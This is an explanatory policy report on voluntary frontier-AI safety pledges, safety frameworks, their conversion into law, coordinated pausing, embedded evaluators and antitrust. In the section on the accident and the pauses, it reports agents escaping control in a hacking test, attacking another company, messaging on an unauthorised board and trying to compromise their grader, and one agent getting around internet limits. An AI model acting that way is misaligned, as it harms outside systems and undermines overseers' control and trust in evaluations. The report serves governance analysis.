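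A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke a commitment. They used only companies' own publications, and only one of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but prefer not to disclose how. But at least one company had disclosed each of the three security practices, which suggests that the others could disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

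The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway. All 16, for example, described what their models could do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising.

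Researchers can't tell from the scores how much the commitments changed companies' behavior without knowing what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making a pledge, on what they did to meet each part of it. They also recommend that governments write pledges precisely enough for outsiders to verify. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. Their answers also showed more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information or accepting reports from outsiders.

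### From a threshold to a decision

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul have four steps. A company names an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way and tests each new model for that ability. The framework lists the safeguards such a model would need, and the company then decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its threshold was whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one test, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it added the safeguards that its framework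 required, including filters that block answers about such weapons and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did less well in the tests, and Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards.

The framework made a difference here. Filters use computing power and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question, so a company interested only in sales would have had some reason to leave them out.

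But Anthropic itself wrote the rules, chose the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted an unclear result. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. There may have been a good reason for the change, since few companies can stop a trusted and skilled insider. But Anthropic made it days before it had to meet the requirement, and didn't need anyone outside the company to approve it.

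*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The core of the Seoul promise was to pause development at a set level of AI ability, but most of the frameworks did not specify that level or put a number on the risk that the company would accept.

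Some of the low scores come from the choice of standard. An aircraft maker can use data from millions of hours of flight to estimate how often an engine fails, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. The assessment also covered documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

There is less evidence about companies' conduct. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the early version as experimental, replied that it was keeping them. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but took about six. Both lapses were delays in publishing documents. Neither involved releasing a model that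 the company's own rules forbade, and neither led to a formal penalty.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, it promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. The new policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

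Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors went ahead. Anthropic gave three other reasons in its announcement: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not introduced the regulation it had hoped for, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

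These reasons are plausible, and the one about competitors matches the model of racing, in which a firm that waits alone loses its market without making the public much safer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that withdraws the promise at that point has given the public little protection. Anthropic did announce and explain the change, which is better than leaving a promise on its website that it no longer meant to keep.

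The new condition is also least likely to require a delay when laboratories are in a close race, which is when a delay would be most valuable. If two laboratories are level and both believe that their next models could be catastrophic, each can truthfully say that it is not in the lead, so neither has to delay under a rule like Anthropic's.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* he was concerned that, with fixed thresholds gone, danger might rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

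Even the earlier frameworks let companies make their safeguards depend on what competitors did. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it might not adopt the measures in its own framework unless other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It said that before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

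The companies argue that the second model able to help a terrorist adds much less danger than the first. This argument has the same weakness as comparing each new open-weight model with those already available, because each release lowers the standard for the next. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival slows this decline but doesn't set a minimum standard.

A clause about rivals might also do some good. A company that wants its competitors to keep their safeguards has a reason to keep its own, because competitors may weaken theirs if it lapses. But that would endanger the public as well as the first company.

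Companies still hold models back when no firm rule requires it, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers, governments and competitors can rely on such a decision only after the company has made it, whereas a dependable pledge would let them plan ahead.

### Three pledges in ten weeks

Companies made three new joint pledges between late September and early December 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

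| | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris call, 9 November | Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | None named as a signatory |
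| Main promise | Four layers of controls and audits | Disclosure, independent evaluation and a way to shut models down | Ten general principles |
| Named penalty | None | None | None |

The first of these has caused some confusion because it is called both the Accord and the Joint Commitment. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the one-page document's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some reports, such as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, use only the second half. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

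Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is also to check them. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

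The Accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on verification because it gives an outside auditor a specific role, which the White House list of 2023 did not do. It is weaker on halting releases because it sets no threshold at which a company must withhold a model. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with modest controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things.

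On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of them:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
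| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended for xAI. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Under the White House's wording, companies need only aim to have the board committee. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 list, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. It will take longer to find out whether the auditor is any good, and each company hires and pays its own auditor.

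Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting the models down. If companies keep these promises, readers could compare models that each developer now describes in its own way.

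It is also the only one of the three in which governments took on a substantial list of duties themselves. They plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The liability rules could eventually matter more than anything the companies promised, because they would also apply to companies that didn't sign.

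The full list of signatories in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) also includes four civil-society organisations, among them SaferAI. Japan is not on the list, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts it as a supporter. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting and stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

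France's statement on the call included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the three. They came out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises conferences, coordinated the drafting. One principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, so developers should rigorously test abilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to ABC Color's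 *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026).

Reports differ on how firmly the companies committed to these principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*, a Reuters story published by Boursorama, says only that the framework was developed with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* mentions representatives who were "on hand" when the foundation published the framework. The difference has little practical effect because the principles include no test of whether a signatory has kept them.

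Anthropic and OpenAI joined all three efforts. Google is missing from the Paris list and Microsoft from the Accord, and no report lists a Chinese company in any of the three. A buyer would have to compare several documents with different wording and signatories to learn what Google has promised about publishing evaluations. The most specific promise is in the Paris document, which Google did not sign.

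### From pledge to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments accept that these commitments carry no penalties, but argue that they are a good way to find out which rules work. A company can try a procedure, others can copy it, and a legislature can then require it of everyone. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions open. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

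Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this view. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice to companies that had never had a framework. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make false statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties that resemble earlier pledges.

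Such a law would have been hard to write in 2022, when legislators had no framework to study. Two years of voluntary practice gave them a model that several companies had shown they could afford.

But California did not write into law the promise companies made in Seoul not to deploy models whose risks they could not control. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in the summer of 2024, a few months after making the Seoul promise. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by whether people used them in dangerous settings. The companies may have had fair objections to the drafting, but the only part of their pledges that became law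 in California was the part that requires them to describe their decisions.

The 2025 law also lets companies revise their frameworks. A developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it could drop the pledge to pause without breaching a legal duty.

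The first public dispute over the law began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only when a model could also act by itself over long periods, and said the text had been ambiguous. Under a purely voluntary framework, OpenAI's interpretation would have been final. The law lets the attorney general take the question to a judge, which is a real gain, but the penalty is small for the companies it covers. They all have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

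Nearly all of the promise to mark AI-generated images also became law. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to place hidden marks in the pictures, video and sound their systems produce, and to offer a free tool that detects them. It allows penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Marking files costs little, and the main companies had already agreed on a technical standard, C2PA, so the law required what most of them were already doing.

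Law can also be less durable than voluntary commitments. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which made some of the White House commitments compulsory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place because the government could not repeal them, though it could not enforce them either.

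### Could a broken pledge help someone win in court?

Even without a new statute, a person harmed by an AI system might use a company's pledge as evidence in court. In an American negligence case, the person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts consider what others in the industry do, and often what the company's own rules required. If 12 companies test for a dangerous ability before release and a 13th does not, the 13th will have trouble arguing that it was unreasonable to expect the test.

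Following common practice does not settle whether a company was negligent. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. An AI company could lose a negligence case even if it had kept every pledge. It could also win after breaking a pledge, if it had taken reasonable care in some other way.

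People already use companies' own rules this way in lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging in part that it had loosened its instructions to ChatGPT about conversations on self-harm. Their claim depends partly on comparing versions of OpenAI's policy, which they could do because OpenAI had published them.

Consumer law offers a second way to enforce voluntary commitments, because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking its promises about privacy, and Facebook settled by accepting a formal order. The agency later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019, eight years after the first accusation, the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

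Both routes work better for ordinary harms than for the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. Courts act after the damage is done, the victims of an engineered disease might never trace it to a particular model, and no company could pay for the harm a pandemic causes. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company says it will not release a model that scores above a stated level on a named test, that statement could one day be strong evidence against it. A cautious lawyer will prefer a statement that couldn't be used this way, such as that prudence is common sense.

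## Could laboratories slow development by agreement among themselves?

If one laboratory stops training, a less careful rival may take the lead, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause. An agreement among all the leading laboratories to stop together would answer that objection. The companies would have to settle what would start and end a pause, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. American competition law could also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less.

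### The 2023 plan for pausing together

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a detailed plan for such an agreement. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. The plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research.
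3. Other developers learn of the failure and hold back their own similar models too.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The third step goes well beyond the companies' own safety frameworks. If laboratory A's model failed a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon, laboratory B would have to stop developing any similar model, even one that had passed every test. Both would also have to restrict similar models already in use. Members therefore could not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

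| Version | Who has to agree | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; each company decides under public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Reputation |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, by contract | The other developers | A penalty set in the contract |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer, with the same auditor | The auditor | Damages for breaking the contract |
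| Required pausing | A legislature | A regulator | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least and think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept. It would apply the same tests to every company and could report a failed test to the others, so they wouldn't need to talk to one another. But a pause could cost a company billions of dollars, so it may refuse to let an outsider order one. A company that has signed the contract could also break it, pay damages and continue development.

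The plan does not define how badly a model must do to fail, or which other models count as similar. Without those definitions, laboratory B could always argue that its model was different. A leading company might also raise a false alarm to hold back its rivals, or a company that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up. If researchers kept improving their methods during the pause, capability could jump when it ended. Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits they expected.

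The Frontier Model Forum has been urged to require its members to commit to pausing, but members still have no duty to stop when another member's model fails.

### An accident, a statement and several pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a test of their hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight, an American law firm. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, so a safety check just before public release would have come too late.

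OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The researchers did not depend on OpenAI for the conclusions in their report, published in August, but six days is a short time to reconstruct what 1,200 agents did.

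Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the end of the month it had 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask their employers to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing arrangements for slowing development before the government got involved.

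Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's. OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

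| Company and month | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to deploy | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | The pause on training environments lasted several weeks |
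| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | OpenAI promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards |

These pauses show that a laboratory can interrupt expensive work at short notice, even while competing with others. They are weaker evidence that laboratories could slow down together. Each company chose which work to stop and when to restart it, and the public learned of the pauses from the companies. Both companies had had trouble with their own models, so neither case tested the hardest part of the GovAI plan, in which a company stops because a rival's model has failed.

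Other companies, including Meta and Xiaomi, kept releasing models. They may have done most of the training before OpenAI paused, so the releases do not prove that these companies refused to slow down. But nothing in the releases suggests that they followed OpenAI's example.

The pauses are also weak evidence of how long a company could keep a pause going. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, and customers and investors who tolerate that may not accept a year's delay.

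### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July accident had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

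Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher who signed the July statement. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed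 was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*.

The last two replies matter most for an agreement, because Meta has the money and chips to continue while others wait, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

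| Step | Who must agree | What someone would check | What a breach could cost | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company and its evaluators | Safety practices, incidents and how the company trains its models | Bad publicity, or a claim under the contract | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators on different terms |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support for some measures | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | A contractual penalty, or a fine if the limits become law | Several general pledges, none of which limits the pace |
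| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Whether laboratories abroad keep the same limits | Sanctions, or the end of the agreement | The United States and China have agreed to talk |

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory for weeks or months and sees much of what its employees see. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside large banks. Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the July accident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures,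 such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the argument fits what happened in July.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

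Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is setting up three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator examines a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has this level of access while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access later.

These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Yet as recently as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The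 companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, but how a company trains a model is both a trade secret and evidence about whether the model is safe.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to escape their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

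These terms fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage someone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

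Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that Altman has not kept his promise. The terms he quotes give Apollo Research some protection. OpenAI may remove confidential information from a report, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell when something is missing.

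Early work by METR at Anthropic shows why such access matters for pacing. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An agreement to limit the pace of progress would depend on numbers like this one, which outsiders could not have worked out from the public report. They still cannot check METR's calculation, because the evidence remains private.

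### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

The companies choose who examines them, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, but money can create conflicts in other ways. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like ordinary contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

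METR is better placed to refuse bad terms. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Alaga and Schuett had warned in 2023 that auditors would give thieves another way to reach a laboratory's secrets, since auditors' defences are unlikely to be as strong as the laboratory's.

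METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the closest thing to the mutual auditor in the GovAI plan. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that only ARC Evals, as METR was then called, could fill the role. But METR cannot order either company to stop, and its contracts give it different access at each. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make the laboratories harder to compare.

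A law could set some of these terms for everyone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This requirement would cover companies that have not volunteered and prevent those that have from ending the arrangement after a critical report.

### What would companies and countries have to agree on?

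The second step could be a set of checkpoints. For example, a model that could find and exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Holland & Knight also list limits on the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Each limit is hard to check for a different reason. Computing power leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use, but a developer with better methods can get a more capable model from the same chips. Tests measure ability directly, but a company can train its models to pass them. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some of the questions secret and checking that the model a company deploys is the one the auditor examined. A limit on using AI in research might be the hardest to check, because an inspector would have to judge how much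 the AI contributed to a discovery.

The pledges that companies signed in the autumn, including the White House Accord, set none of these limits. OpenAI decided in November to publish the perplexity of its models, which could serve as one measure for a limit, but rivals would have to trust the figures and agree on a number.

An agreement among companies in democracies would also leave out Chinese laboratories. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought worries about this were overblown, because Chinese companies lagged behind, had trouble getting advanced chips and would not gain much from a short American pause. The argument that they lag behind is weaker now that China supplies many of the strongest free models. A slowdown of a year or two would also be much longer than the pauses Alaga and Schuett had in mind.

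Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. It described a meaningful pause as one in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions. No company can arrange that alone, because foreign laboratories answer to their own governments and inspectors would need permission to enter the country. Amodei also wants to preserve America's lead, so China would have to see some benefit in an agreement that kept it in second place. It might accept one to avoid an accident that would hurt both countries, or in return for chips.

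### Why could a pause break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. These include price-fixing and deals to limit output, such as three bakers agreeing to bake fewer loaves so that the price of bread rises.

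Laboratories that promise one another to delay their models are also formally agreeing to supply less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies competition law to the GovAI plan. He sees little risk if each company decides for itself, because then no agreement exists. A contract among the companies carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Features such as written duties, inspections and penalties make a pause dependable, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove an agreement.

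Safety may not count as a defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient where the harm would be catastrophic and would fall on people outside the market. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

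Past experience gives some reason to suspect such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Like an agreement among AI laboratories to slow development, the alleged agreement would have slowed research, but it would have left the public with dirtier air.

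The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 protects some joint projects. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if the partners have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of three times as much. Several laboratories could build a shared tool for detecting deceptive models with little legal risk. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, such as a promise not to train a larger model, except where the restriction is needed to protect the venture's own secrets. Holland & Knight call the protection "partial" and recommend involving the government.

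In a footnote, Amodei mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" as possible solutions. Federal agencies could quickly promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and the states could still do so. Congress could protect the companies from those suits as well. Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law requiring developers to stop at a specified level of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he doubts that Congress will pass one soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would accept a pause. They have opened an inquiry into their rules on cooperation between competitors.

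The first of Amodei's steps needs no exemption, since a company can admit an evaluator without consulting its rivals.

### Would pacing create a cartel?

In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that slow down together can spend less on training and sell each model for longer before a better one replaces it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a cartel offers its members much the same benefit. In the two-firm example, an agreement could be equally profitable for both firms whether it prevented an accident or merely protected their sales.

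How much an agreement would protect the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and company B's scores 80. If the agreement caps all models at 110, B can catch up completely. If it instead limits improvement to 10 points a year, A can reach 110 in a year and B only 90, so A keeps its 20-point lead. A leading company that wanted to shut out competition would prefer the yearly limit. The cap is harder to explain as a cartel, although it would still let every company save money by not developing more capable models.

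Defenders of pacing can also point out that a cartel would be unlikely to invite outside evaluators who have a right to publish what they find, or to ask for laws that bind its own members. This point is fair but limited, because evaluators look for dangerous models and have not been asked to look for higher prices. An established company may also support strict rules because it can afford them more easily than a newcomer can.

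Felstead wants laboratories to be able to coordinate on safety, but he opposes any general exemption and would attach conditions to a narrow one to keep laboratories from using it to hide collusion. Hanley and Rao also want companies to keep talking about safety, and offer a structure for those talks until Washington provides what they call "real leadership".

American law has one model for supervised talks between competitors. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies when it finds a threat to national defence. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, the attorney general must approve the agreement, and companies that stay within it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. In talks about AI, officials could allow companies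 to discuss test results and safeguards but forbid any mention of prices or customers. However, those officials would answer to a president who has said that he is the only guardrail AI needs.

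## What can international institutions do about frontier AI today?

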